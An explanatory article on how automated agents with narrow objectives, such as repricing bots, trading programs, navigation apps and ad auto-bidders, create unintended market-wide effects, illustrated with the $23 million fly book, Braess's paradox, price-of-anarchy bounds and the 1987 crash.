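# Unintended effects of narrowly optimised automated agents on markets and institutions

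## Narrow objectives, automated agents and the systems they share

An automated agent is software that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. These agents set prices in online shops, trade shares and screen job applications. People nearly always give them a narrow objective, which covers only some consequences of an action, usually those for the agent's owner. The objective therefore usually leaves out costs and benefits that fall on others, which economists call externalities. When many agents share a market or an institution, their combined actions can have a system-level effect, a change to the whole market or institution that no single agent aimed at. Economists, computer scientists and financial regulators study how these effects arise and when they do damage.

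### A book for $23 million

A small and fairly harmless case shows most of the elements of the problem. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, looked on Amazon for a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, and two new copies were listed at more than $1.7 million each. The next day both new copies were listed at about $2.8 million, and Eisen began regularly checking the page and recording the prices, as he recounted in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

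Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If bordeebook's price was *p* at the start of a round, profnath's went to 0.9983*p* and bordeebook's then went to 1.270589 × 0.9983*p*, or about 1.268*p*. Each full round therefore raised the price by almost 27%, and after *n* rounds it stood at *p* × 1.268ⁿ. On his second day of watching, Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds take that to $23.7 million, and the listing peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 for shipping. A day later profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's fell to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. Starting from $134.97, the two programs would have needed about 51 rounds, or some seven weeks at one round a day, to get back to the peak, so the two shops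 may have left their software alone for a long time.

Each rule makes sense by itself. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. He thought that bordeebook had none and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract an order; it would then have to buy the book from another seller, so it added a margin to cover the purchase. Neither program had a price ceiling, as he pointed out, and a ceiling would have stopped the climb. The price rose because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. Had profnath undercut its rival by 22% instead of 0.17%, the product would have been slightly less than 1 and the same programs would have lowered the price towards zero. Nobody could have predicted either outcome from one seller's rule alone. Such rules were ordinary. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book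 on flies*, quoted a Financial Times account of software that always kept a seller's price, for example, $1 below a rival's.

### Malfunction, bad specification and side effect

Such episodes are of three kinds, though people tend to describe them all as algorithms "going wrong". In a malfunction, the software departs from its instructions, as when a misplaced decimal point turns a price of $106 into one of $10,600. With a badly specified goal, the software follows its instructions, but they fail to express what the owner wanted. In the third kind, the software follows its instructions and they express what the owner wanted, but the result harms somebody else.

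The owner of an automated agent will repair a malfunction or rewrite a bad goal as soon as he notices it, because it loses him money. If the agent earns him a profit at other people's expense, he has no such reason to fix it, and may not know about the harm. Remedies then have to come from an exchange, a regulator or the law.

The fly book is mostly a case of bad specification, which became visible when two programs interacted. Neither seller can have wanted to ask $23 million for a book that no one would buy at that price, and buyers lost little because they could still afford used copies. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reported that Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, spoke in November 2026 of "principal-agent misalignment". This is a gap between the person who delegates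 a task and the agent that carries it out. An externality can arise without such a gap, even from a perfectly obedient agent, so making the agent more obedient will not remove it.

### How an exchange works

Much of the field evidence on system-level effects comes from financial markets, where exchanges keep detailed records of orders and trades. An exchange maintains an order book for each share, which lists the unmatched offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks). Suppose the book for some share looks like this.

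| Bids (offers to buy) | Asks (offers to sell) |
|---|---|
| 200 shares at $9.99 | 100 shares at $10.01 |
| 300 shares at $9.98 | 200 shares at $10.02 |
| 500 shares at $9.95 | 500 shares at $10.05 |

Anyone who wants to trade at once must accept the prices on the other side. A fund that sells 600 shares immediately gets $9.99 for 200 of them, $9.98 for 300 and $9.95 for the last 100. The sale lowers the best bid from $9.99 to $9.95. This four-cent fall is its price impact, the amount by which a trade of a given size moves the price.

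Many of the waiting offers come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices. In return they take on risk, since a market maker who buys at $9.99 just before bad news arrives is left holding shares worth less. Liquidity, the ease of trading a given amount quickly without moving the price much, comes largely from offers like these, which their owners can ordinarily cancel. Suppose one market maker had posted the whole bid at $9.98 and 400 of the 500 shares at $9.95, and now withdraws both. The next bid below $9.95 is for 1,000 shares at $9.80. The same sale of 600 shares now takes the best bid down to $9.80, a price impact of 19 cents instead of four.

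The fund's selling program may well take account of the price impact on its own 600 shares, for instance by splitting the order into small pieces. Its calculation leaves out the externality, which is the effect of the lower price on others, such as the next seller or a lender who holds the same shares as security for a loan. This externality need not be harmful, because the next buyer gains what the next seller loses. It becomes harmful when the fall forces others to sell shares they would rather have kept, or when market makers withdraw and leave hardly anyone to trade with.

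Side effects can also be beneficial. Economists use "price informativeness" to mean how closely prices reflect what is known about an asset's value. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) cites recent evidence that machine learning can make share prices more informative, which helps people who never paid for the analysis.

### Three generations of agent

Fixed-rule algorithms follow instructions that a person wrote in advance. The two booksellers' programs worked this way, as does much trading software, such as programs that split a large order into smaller ones over a period to get close to that period's average price. Someone who reads the code can tell what the agent will do in any situation, but not which situations it will meet, as the case of the fly book shows.

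Reinforcement learners work out their own rules by trial and error, given a goal, such as profit, and a set of possible actions. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a common form, Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table that estimates the payoff of each action in each situation. This table becomes the agent's strategy. After each action, the agent moves the estimate for that action and situation part of the way towards the outcome it has just experienced. One setting controls how much weight a new experience gets relative to earlier ones. Another controls how often the agent tries something other than the action that currently looks best, and designers usually let this experimenting fade as the estimates improve.

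Goldstein, an economist at the Wharton School, concludes that studying each learner in isolation is not enough. Every entry in an agent's table depends on feedback from the market, which includes other learners whose tables are also changing. One multiplication was enough to explain the case of the two booksellers, but he thinks a theoretical solution for interacting learners on this scale is currently out of reach, so he and his colleagues simulate markets and observe the results.

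LLM agents, the newest generation, make decisions using a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. The model takes a description of its situation and goal as input and outputs text stating what to do. It relies on patterns learned in training and on the description, rather than on a table of payoffs.

The generation of AI agents in a market can matter as much as their goal. In the European Central Bank's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), four economists put Q-learning agents and LLM agents through the same simulated game, in which investors decide whether to pull their money out of a mutual fund. Investors who stayed risked getting nothing, while those who left received a small but certain return. The Q-learning agents all left, even when the fund was sound enough to survive. Each default during training lowered an agent's estimate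 of the return from staying, and once it stopped staying, it had little chance to learn that staying would have paid more. The LLM agents never left a strong fund. When the fund's condition was middling, however, identical models with the same instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and some left while others stayed.

Results like these come from simulations because, as Goldstein notes, no available data show which market participants rely on which algorithms. Researchers can therefore learn little from trading records about how learning algorithms affect a market, a limitation that affects nearly everything known about the newer agents. Goldstein still thinks the simulated results are quite credible, because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, has no awareness of being in a laboratory. That is a fair point about the agents, but the simulated market is far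 simpler than a real one and may reward different behaviour.

### How much is automated now

According to the ECB article, algorithmic trading "based on machine learning" makes up 60–70% of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets. The article attributes the figure to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for Economic Policy Research and IESE Business School. The figure is plausible for algorithmic trading of every kind but probably too high for trading based on machine learning.

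The main reason for doubt comes from a practitioner report, *AI in Trading* (2026) by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), which found that many firms automate most of their trading decisions but that advanced AI in markets is still fairly new. Most often, the AI is a small module in a larger system. It forecasts a price or a volume, and ordinary code then places the order. If one learned forecast is enough to make the whole trade "based on machine learning", the ECB and FMSB accounts can both be right, but then we learn little from the label about what decides the trade. The FMSB is a body of market firms with an obvious interest in sounding reassuring, and it looked at wholesale markets, not only at shares. Even so, its description is much more specific than the ECB article's single phrase.

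When a fund manager decides to sell a million shares and an execution program sells them in a thousand pieces, the whole million can count as algorithmic volume, even though a person decided whether to sell. The safest reading is that algorithms handle well over half of share trading in these markets, that many of them follow fixed rules, and that no one outside the firms knows how many learn.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published their fourth survey on AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It covers AI agents in the newer sense, and 105 of the 196 firms that responded answered the detailed questions about them. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) breaks down the answers from those 105 firms.

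| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

These shares count firms rather than agents, and they overlap because one firm can use several sorts of agent. The 2% comes to about two firms. Most of the agents in use recommend an action and leave people to decide on it and carry it out, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). A tool that only recommends is not an automated agent in the strict sense, so the headline figure of 80% overstates how far firms have handed over control. No more than 9% of firms had agents executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes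 for customers, or planned to within a year. Legal 500 cautions that the findings describe the firms that answered, not the whole sector.

The two sets of numbers are consistent because they describe different generations of technology. Older algorithms already do most of the trading, and their effects are visible in market records. The newer agents mostly advise, and evidence about what they would do if allowed to act on their own comes largely from simulations. Dependence on shared suppliers is more advanced. Lewis Silkin reports that, in the same survey, the three largest providers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the relationships that firms listed.

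### From narrow goals to wider damage

Regulators have begun to name the routes. The Financial Policy Committee's November 2026 assessment considered what happens when many AI agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Hall, in the account of Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, warned of collusion, larger price swings and a threat to liquidity. Research on markets and on other institutions points to five mechanisms:

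- Selling can feed on itself. One agent's sale lowers the price, and the lower price sets off the selling rules of others, as happened in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.
- Trading firms race for speed, since each gains by being slightly faster than its rivals, while the cost of the race falls on all of them and on the investors they trade with.
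- Learning algorithms can settle into restrained competition and keep prices or profits high without any agreement between their owners.
- Many decision makers may rely on the same model, or on very similar ones, and then make the same mistake at the same time.
- People adapt to automated decisions. Applicants, sellers and writers change what they do to suit the program that ranks them, and the program's measurements come to mean something else.

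## Why choices that are best for each agent can be worse for all

All five mechanisms start from a gap between what each agent maximises and what matters for the system as a whole. This gap can be described compactly with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Agent *i* chooses an action *a*ᵢ to maximise its objective, *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ), where *a*₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the other agents. The welfare of the system is a separate function, *W*, of all the agents' actions. In an equilibrium, each *a*ᵢ gives the highest *u*ᵢ available given *a*₋ᵢ, regardless of *W*, so no agent gains by changing its own action alone.

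In the simplest case, *W* is the sum of the agents' payoffs. A small change in agent *i*'s action then changes *W* by ∂*u*ᵢ/∂*a*ᵢ, the agent's own gain, plus the sum of ∂*u*ⱼ/∂*a*ᵢ over every other agent *j*. The agent stops adjusting when its own term reaches zero, but a planner maximising *W* would stop only when the sum of both terms reached zero. The second term is the externality, and unless it is zero, the agent and the planner stop in different places. Often *W* also has to count people who are not players, such as the customers of two shops whose programs set prices. The agents can then get high payoffs while *W* falls.

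### A shortcut that slows everyone down

In 1968 Dietrich Braess, a German mathematician, published an example in which a new road makes every journey longer. In the usual version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through A or through B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, since otherwise some would save time by switching routes, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

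Now a free, instantaneous shortcut opens from A to B. The first driver to use it takes both narrow roads in about 40 minutes and saves nearly 25. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is less than 45, so the route over both narrow roads is the fastest whatever anyone else does. Everybody ends up on it and needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85.

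| Situation | Drivers on each route | Minutes per driver |
|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 2,000 through A, 2,000 through B | 65 |
| Shortcut, drivers choose | 4,000 through A, then B | 80 |
| Shortcut, planner chooses | 1,750 through A only, 1,750 through B only, 500 through both | 64.7 on average |

The planner's figure comes from comparing the time an extra driver adds on each road. Together, *T* drivers on a narrow road spend *T*²/100 minutes on it, so one more driver adds about 2*T*/100 minutes to the total. The planner keeps adding drivers until this equals the 45 minutes of the wide road, at *T* = 2,250. Then 500 drivers take the shortcut and travel for 45 minutes, while 3,500 take the old routes and travel for 67.5. On average this is hardly better than having no shortcut, and most drivers are slightly worse off than before it opened. The plan would also need enforcement, because any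 of the 3,500 could save over 20 minutes by taking the shortcut.

No driver in the 80-minute equilibrium has made a mistake. Each driver adds a hundredth of a minute to 4,000 journeys on each of two roads, a total of 80 minutes of delay, but bears almost none of it. The effect doesn't depend on human psychology either. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) describes a weight hanging from an arrangement of springs and strings that obeys the same equations. Cutting one of the taut strings makes the weight rise.

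### The price of anarchy

For a road network, the price of anarchy is the average travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible average travel time. A value of 1 means that selfish choices add no travel time. In Braess's network with the shortcut, it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, for networks of any size and layout, the ratio never exceeds 4/3 when the delay on every road is a linear function of its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the total.

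The bound has a short proof. Let *x*ₑ be the traffic on road *e* at equilibrium, *y*ₑ the traffic that the planner would put there, and ℓₑ(*x*) = *a*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ the delay, with neither constant negative. At equilibrium no driver would gain by moving to the route that the planner had in mind for him. Added up over all drivers, this gives

Σ ℓₑ(*x*ₑ)*x*ₑ ≤ Σ ℓₑ(*x*ₑ)*y*ₑ.

The left side is the total cost at equilibrium, *C*(*x*). Because (*y* − *x*/2)² cannot be negative, *xy* is at most *y*² + *x*²/4, so each term on the right is at most ℓₑ(*y*ₑ)*y*ₑ + ¼ℓₑ(*x*ₑ)*x*ₑ. Adding these up gives *C*(*x*) ≤ *C*(*y*) + ¼*C*(*x*), which rearranges to *C*(*x*) ≤ 4/3 × *C*(*y*).

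There is no such ceiling when delays are not linear. Suppose there are two parallel roads. The first always takes 60 minutes, and the second takes 60*x*ᵖ minutes when a share *x* of the drivers uses it. The second is never slower, so every driver takes it and spends an hour there. If *p* is 1, a planner would split the drivers evenly and reduce the average to 45 minutes, which is the 4/3 case again. If *p* is 10, so that the road flows freely until it is almost full and then jams, the planner would send 79% of drivers down it and the average would fall to about 17 minutes. The ratio is then 3.5, and it grows without limit as *p* rises. Roughgarden and Tardos still showed that drivers who choose selfishly never spend more time in total than twice as many drivers would under the planner's arrangement. The harm from selfish choices therefore depends heavily on how abruptly a shared resource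 slows down as more people use it.

### When agents learn instead of calculating

*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) showed that many bounds on equilibria still hold when the agents never reach equilibrium. The proof above used the equilibrium only in its first inequality, which learners can satisfy on average.

The agents must have "no regret", meaning that over many rounds, each agent's average cost is no higher than if it had taken its best single action in every round, with everyone else behaving as they did. Fairly simple algorithms achieve this, up to an error that shrinks over time, by gradually shifting towards actions that have done well. If every driver learns this way, the first inequality holds for the average over all days, even if traffic never settles down. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so average cost stays within 4/3 of the best possible.

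Roughgarden's general version applies to any game in which every pair of outcomes *s* and *s** satisfies

Σ *C*ᵢ(*s**ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≤ λ*C*(*s**) + μ*C*(*s*),

where *C*ᵢ is the cost to player *i*, *C* is the total, and μ is less than 1. On the left, each player in turn moves alone from *s* to his part of *s**. Small values of λ and μ mean that players can do only limited damage to one another. The cost of any equilibrium, and the long-run average cost of any no-regret learners, is then at most λ/(1 − μ) times the minimum. For linear delays and a finite number of players, each big enough to affect the traffic, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 work, which gives a bound of 5/2.

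This is only partly reassuring about learning agents. Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in many simulated markets, has no general no-regret guarantee when its opponents are also learning. The bound also covers only the players' own costs, and when learning sellers keep prices high, most of the loss falls on buyers, who are not players in the game.

### Navigation apps

Drivers chose routes selfishly long before they had smartphones. In *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) thought real city traffic was probably closer to the selfish equilibrium than to the planner's optimum, since drivers do not bear the delay they cause others. A navigation app only recommends a route, but drivers who follow it behave much like the selfish drivers in the theory. In simulations, *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility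 Management* (2017) found that wider use of apps moved cars off freeways and onto city roads, where traffic lights and stop signs handle large flows badly.

The most detailed evidence comes from Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*. They simulated morning peak traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS records of real trips and the routes that Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom settings recommended for them. They raised the share of drivers who followed the recommendations from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The other drivers took randomly altered versions of the fastest route, to imitate people who know the city imperfectly.

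At full adoption, drivers used up to 14% fewer stretches of road than with no app at all. In light traffic this mostly did no harm, and emissions of carbon dioxide usually fell. In heavy traffic the result depended on the city:

- In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption.
- In Florence, the savings were greatest when 70–80% of drivers used an app, and shrank after that.
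- In Rome, the best level of adoption was between 20% and 70%, depending on the service. Beyond it, four of the six services eventually pushed emissions above the level without any app, by 9.1% for Bing Maps and 0.5% for TomTom's fastest-route setting.

Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the apps in Rome sent cars to main roads that were already busy, while those in Milan sent them to roads with spare capacity. An experiment on an artificial grid supports this. With a single stream of cars, emissions kept falling as more drivers took the fastest route, but once two streams had to cross, the reductions levelled off.

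TomTom's eco-routing, which weighs fuel against travel time, followed the same pattern as the rest. It calculates each route separately and leaves out the fuel that other drivers burn in the resulting queue, even though its objective seems public-spirited.

Apps helped in most of the simulated cases, so these results do not show that they are bad for cities. Google's simulation of Salt Lake City, which Cornacchia and colleagues cite, found a 6.5% cut in average travel time. Cornacchia and colleagues also used routes for typical rather than live traffic, so their simulated drivers could not turn away from a jam as it formed. They expect that feedback between apps and traffic would make the concentration worse, but it might equally relieve it, at least if drivers do not all react together. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, modelled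 live recommendations and found that general adoption can make traffic swing back and forth between highways, as drivers keep leaving whichever has just filled up. They proposed slowing the rate at which travellers react to congestion.

Almost all of this evidence comes from models. A controlled trial on real roads would need a large share of a city's drivers to cooperate, including those who do not use the app being studied.

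### Automated advertising bids

Online advertising has gone further in handing over decisions. Each time someone opens a page or runs a search, an auction decides which advertisement appears, and for many advertisers an automated agent places the bids. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) surveys the theory of these agents. Everyone who wrote it worked at Google, which sells advertising and offers such agents. A typical agent gets as much value as it can, in clicks or sales, while keeping its average return on spending above a target, and does not weigh the cost of each advertisement separately.

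In a simple example, two advertising slots are for sale, and the highest bidder for each wins and pays the second-highest bid. A shoe shop values the first slot at $100 and the second at $1. A hotel values the second at $100 and has no use for the first. Each advertiser's bidding agent must maximise the total value it wins without spending more than that value. The hotel's agent bids $100 for the second slot. The shop's agent gets the first slot for nothing, so it can afford to overpay for the second. It bids $150 and wins the second slot for $100. It has now spent $100 for $101 of value, which its instructions allow. The hotel's agent cannot win the slot back without paying $150 for something worth $100. This outcome is an equilibrium, and it yields $101 of value where $200 was possible.

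Lowering the second slot's value to the shop can bring the loss arbitrarily close to half, but no higher. In 2019 Gagan Aggarwal, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru and Aranyak Mehta proved that the price of anarchy in such auctions is exactly 2 when the agents scale all their bids up or down together. They measured welfare as the most that advertisers could pay within their budgets and targets.

Aggarwal and colleagues survey later attempts to improve on this. Auctions in which winners pay their own bids also have a price of anarchy of 2, or about 2.19 if some bidders maximise profit instead of value. With two bidders, an auction that sometimes gives the slot to the runner-up lowers the figure to about 1.9, and another randomised design lowers it to 1.8. No known design of this kind keeps the figure clearly below 2 for larger numbers of bidders, unless the auctioneer already knows something about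 the advertisers' values.

The agents may not reach an equilibrium. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) notes that finding one is computationally hard even in simple cases. The outcome can also depend on the starting point. Had the hotel's agent opened with a bid of $102, the shop's agent could not have afforded the second slot, and each advertiser would have got the slot it valued. With three bidders, according to the survey, bids can cycle forever. But if all the agents follow certain standard learning rules, welfare stays at or above half the optimum even if the bids never settle, much as Roughgarden's argument would suggest.

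These are worst cases, and no one should read the factor of 2 as an estimate of what advertisers actually lose.

### When self-interest is enough

Under the first welfare theorem, however, self-interested choices in a competitive market lead to an efficient outcome, one where no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose another way of sharing out the same goods would help one person and hurt nobody. At market prices, that person's new bundle must cost more than he could spend, or he would have bought it. By similar reasoning, everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. The new bundles would therefore cost more in total than all the goods in the economy, which is impossible because they consist of the same goods.

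This is a strong case for narrow objectives. A baker's software does not need data on who is hungry, because the price of bread already reflects it. The shoe shop and the hotel would have done fine if their agents had maximised profit, because under second-price rules the best bid is then the slot's true value to the bidder, and each slot goes to whoever values it most. Software that compares prices for buyers may even bring real markets closer to the theorem's conditions. However, efficiency is a modest standard, because an outcome in which one person owns nearly everything can meet it, although almost any *W* that gives weight to the poor would rank that outcome low.

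The theorem needs five conditions. Two are that people always prefer a little more of something and that markets settle at prices where supply equals demand. The mechanisms in the rest of this subject mostly violate the other three.

| Condition | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| Everything people care about has a price, including risk | Forced selling hurts holders who could not insure against it; firms that share a model do not pay for the greater risk of failing together |
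| Nobody can influence prices | Learning sellers hold prices up; large orders move the market |
| Buyers and sellers know the same relevant facts | Fast traders see that an offer is out of date before its owner can cancel it; applicants know things about themselves that a ranking program cannot observe |

Braess's network has no price for road space. Roughgarden and Tardos restate an older result that, for a broad class of delay functions, selfish drivers would produce exactly the planner's traffic if each one counted the delay he causes to others as his own. At the planner's optimum, a driver on a narrow road causes 22.5 minutes of delay to others. If each narrow road has a toll worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time, travel time and tolls add up to the equivalent of 90 minutes on all three routes, so even a selfish driver has no reason to switch.

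### When the objective is only a stand-in

So far *u*ᵢ has mostly been what the agent's owner wanted. In practice it is often a proxy, something easier to measure that is usually correlated with the real goal. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. Goodhart's law is the broader claim that a measure becomes less reliable when people or programs aim at it.

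Part of the problem is that an agent that picks the option with the highest score is likely to pick one that is overrated. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal spread. On average, only half of the winner's lead over a typical option is real. As the agent searches more options, the winning score and the error in it both tend to grow. The problem gets worse when the agent can raise the score without raising the true value, as when a program that maximises clicks buys advertising space where people tap by accident. People may also change their behaviour in response to the program. Researchers call a prediction "performative" when its use changes the outcome it predicts.

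Goodhart's law can do damage with only one agent, whereas Braess's paradox needs several and occurs even if each has exactly the right objective. The two failures are easy to confuse because they often occur together, as they did in the advertising example. The shop's owner overpaid by $99 for the second slot because the shop's agent maximised total value under a cap on average cost, which is a poor proxy for profit. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, advertisers can find it difficult to express in money what a click or a sale is worth, which helps explain why they settle for such goals. The hotel lost its slot because the shop's objective took no account of the hotel's interests. Telling the shop's agent to maximise profit would fix both problems in this case. The drivers in Braess's network already have the goal they want, a short journey, so any fix has to change the tolls or the roads.

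## Automated selling that causes more selling

Many investors and lenders use programs that sell automatically when prices fall. A stop-loss order sells a holding once its price drops to a set level, and a lender's program sells a borrower's shares when they no longer cover the loan. These rules protect whoever sets them, but one program's sale can lower the price enough to trigger another's.

### The size of the loop

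Suppose that for every 1% fall in price, the rules in a market together sell *q* units, and that each unit sold lowers the price by λ%. Bad news then takes *s*% off the price. The rules sell *qs* units, which lowers the price by another λ*qs*%. This second fall triggers sales too, and every round is λ*q* times as large as the one before. As long as λ*q* is below 1, the total fall is

*s* + (λ*q*)*s* + (λ*q*)²*s* + … = *s*/(1 − λ*q*).

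If the rules sell 5 units per 1% fall and each unit sold lowers the price by 0.1%, λ*q* is 0.5. A first shock of 2% triggers the sale of 10 units, which lowers the price by another 1%. That fall triggers the sale of 5 more units, which lowers the price by another 0.5%. Each further fall is half the previous one, and the price ends up 4% lower in total.

| λ*q* | Total fall after a 2% shock |
|---|---|
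| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 40% |

When the ratio is 1, each round of selling causes a fall as large as the one that set it off, and the total fall has no limit. When the ratio is above 1, each fall is larger than the last. In a real market, the price stops falling when the programs have nothing left to sell, buyers decide the price is absurdly low, or the exchange halts trading.

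The table shows why such a market can seem safe for years. Raising the product of *q* and λ from 0 to 0.5 adds only two percentage points to the fall, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds twenty. Only the product matters, as with the two booksellers' multipliers, and both numbers can change. *q* grows when more investors adopt the rule, and λ rises when market makers withdraw their offers, as they tend to do when prices fall fast.

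### Portfolio insurance

In the 1980s many American pension funds wanted to profit from a rising share market without risking a large loss. They could have bought put options, contracts that give the holder the right to sell at a fixed price. Portfolio insurance imitates a put option by moving money from shares into cash as the market falls and back into shares as it rises.

In a simplified version, a fund has $100 million and wants never to have less than $80 million. It holds shares worth three times the difference between its total value and $80 million, so it starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $54 million and the whole fund $94 million. Three times the new difference is $42 million, so the fund must sell $12 million of shares, more than a fifth of what it holds. The real models came from the mathematics of options,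 but the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash, found that they typically required similar sales, of over 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall.

Most of the insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows an index of share prices, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. Other traders, called index arbitrageurs, bought the cheaper futures and sold the shares, which spread the selling to the share market. Computers calculated what to sell, but people still placed many of the orders and sometimes changed the plan, so portfolio insurance was not strictly an automated agent.

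The strategy covered $60–90 billion of shares by October 1987, after growing more than fourfold that year. Selling 20% of those shares for each 10% fall makes *q* about $1.2–1.8 billion of sales per 1% fall. The insurance also encouraged pension funds to put more money into shares beforehand, because their managers expected to be able to sell quickly.

### 19 October 1987

Between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by about 10%. Poor trade figures and a bill to abolish tax benefits for company takeovers first triggered the fall. By Friday evening, the insurers had sold less than $4 billion, although their models required sales of at least $12 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Professional traders could see that more sales were coming, and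 some sold first, hoping to buy back at a lower price.

The insurers sold heavily from the opening on Monday. A late-morning rally did not last. Between 11:40 and 2:00 the insurers sold $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares, and the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950. Then delays in the stock exchange's electronic order system deterred the arbitrageurs, who had been buying futures. Futures sank far below the matching share prices, which made shares look expensive and scared off potential buyers. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter and closed down 508 points, or 22.6%.

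That day the insurers sold the equivalent of $4 billion in futures, over 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. Three of them also sold nearly $2 billion of shares, out of $21 billion traded on the New York Stock Exchange. Even so, these sales were a small fraction of what their formulas required.

On Tuesday, the futures exchange suspended trading at 12:15, which cut most of the insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures reopened shortly after 1:00, the insurers resumed selling, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The timing fits the loop well, although several companies were announcing plans to buy back their own shares at about that time, which could also have raised prices.

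The task force blamed "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds, made worse by traders who sold in anticipation of it. In its view, the insurers had relied on an "illusion of liquidity". The market could absorb any one fund's sales, but each fund had planned as if no others would sell.

### How much the insurers' sales explain

Economists have argued ever since about whether these sales were large enough to matter. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out in 1988 that on 19 October the insurers sold shares worth only 0.2% of the American stock market. They asked how such small sales could lower prices by 20% in a market famous for its liquidity.

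This is a dispute about λ. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) puts the insurers' sales over four days at $13.75 billion, or 0.63% of the market. Conventional estimates, based on studies of individual companies' shares, hold that selling 1% of a company lowers its price by at most 1%, so these sales should have lowered prices by at most 0.63%. Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that a busy market runs on a faster clock. By their calculation, one day in the whole share market is equivalent to about 225 days in a single, less liquid share. Selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is then like selling 5% of that share's daily volume every day for 225 days. They estimated price impact from some 400,000 orders in individual shares and, after adjusting for this difference in speed, calculated that the insurers' sales would lower prices by 16.77%.

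Dividing each estimate by $13.75 billion gives a value of λ. Prices fell 32% in all, so the insurers sold about $0.43 billion for each 1% fall, much less than they would have sold by following their models.

| | Conventional estimate | Kyle and Obizhaeva |
|---|---|---|
| Fall due to the insurers' sales | 0.63% | 16.77% |
| λ, per $1 billion sold | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| λ*q*, at the pace they actually sold | 0.02 | 0.52 |
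| λ*q*, had they fully followed their models | 0.05–0.08 | 1.5–2.2 |

On the conventional estimate, portfolio insurance had little effect. On the other, it roughly doubled a fall that would have been about 15% without it, and the fall would have been worse if the insurers had not fallen behind in their selling. The arithmetic is crude, since λ must have changed from hour to hour. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula is also rather imprecise. It gives a fall of 46% for the crash of October 1929, when prices fell 25%, and 0.6% for the Flash Crash of May 2010, when they fell 5%. Kyle had worked for the Brady task force, so he was no more neutral than Leland. Still, the conventional λ is based on trading in individual companies' shares, and when everyone wants to leave shares altogether, a buyer has no similar share to sell to offset the purchase.

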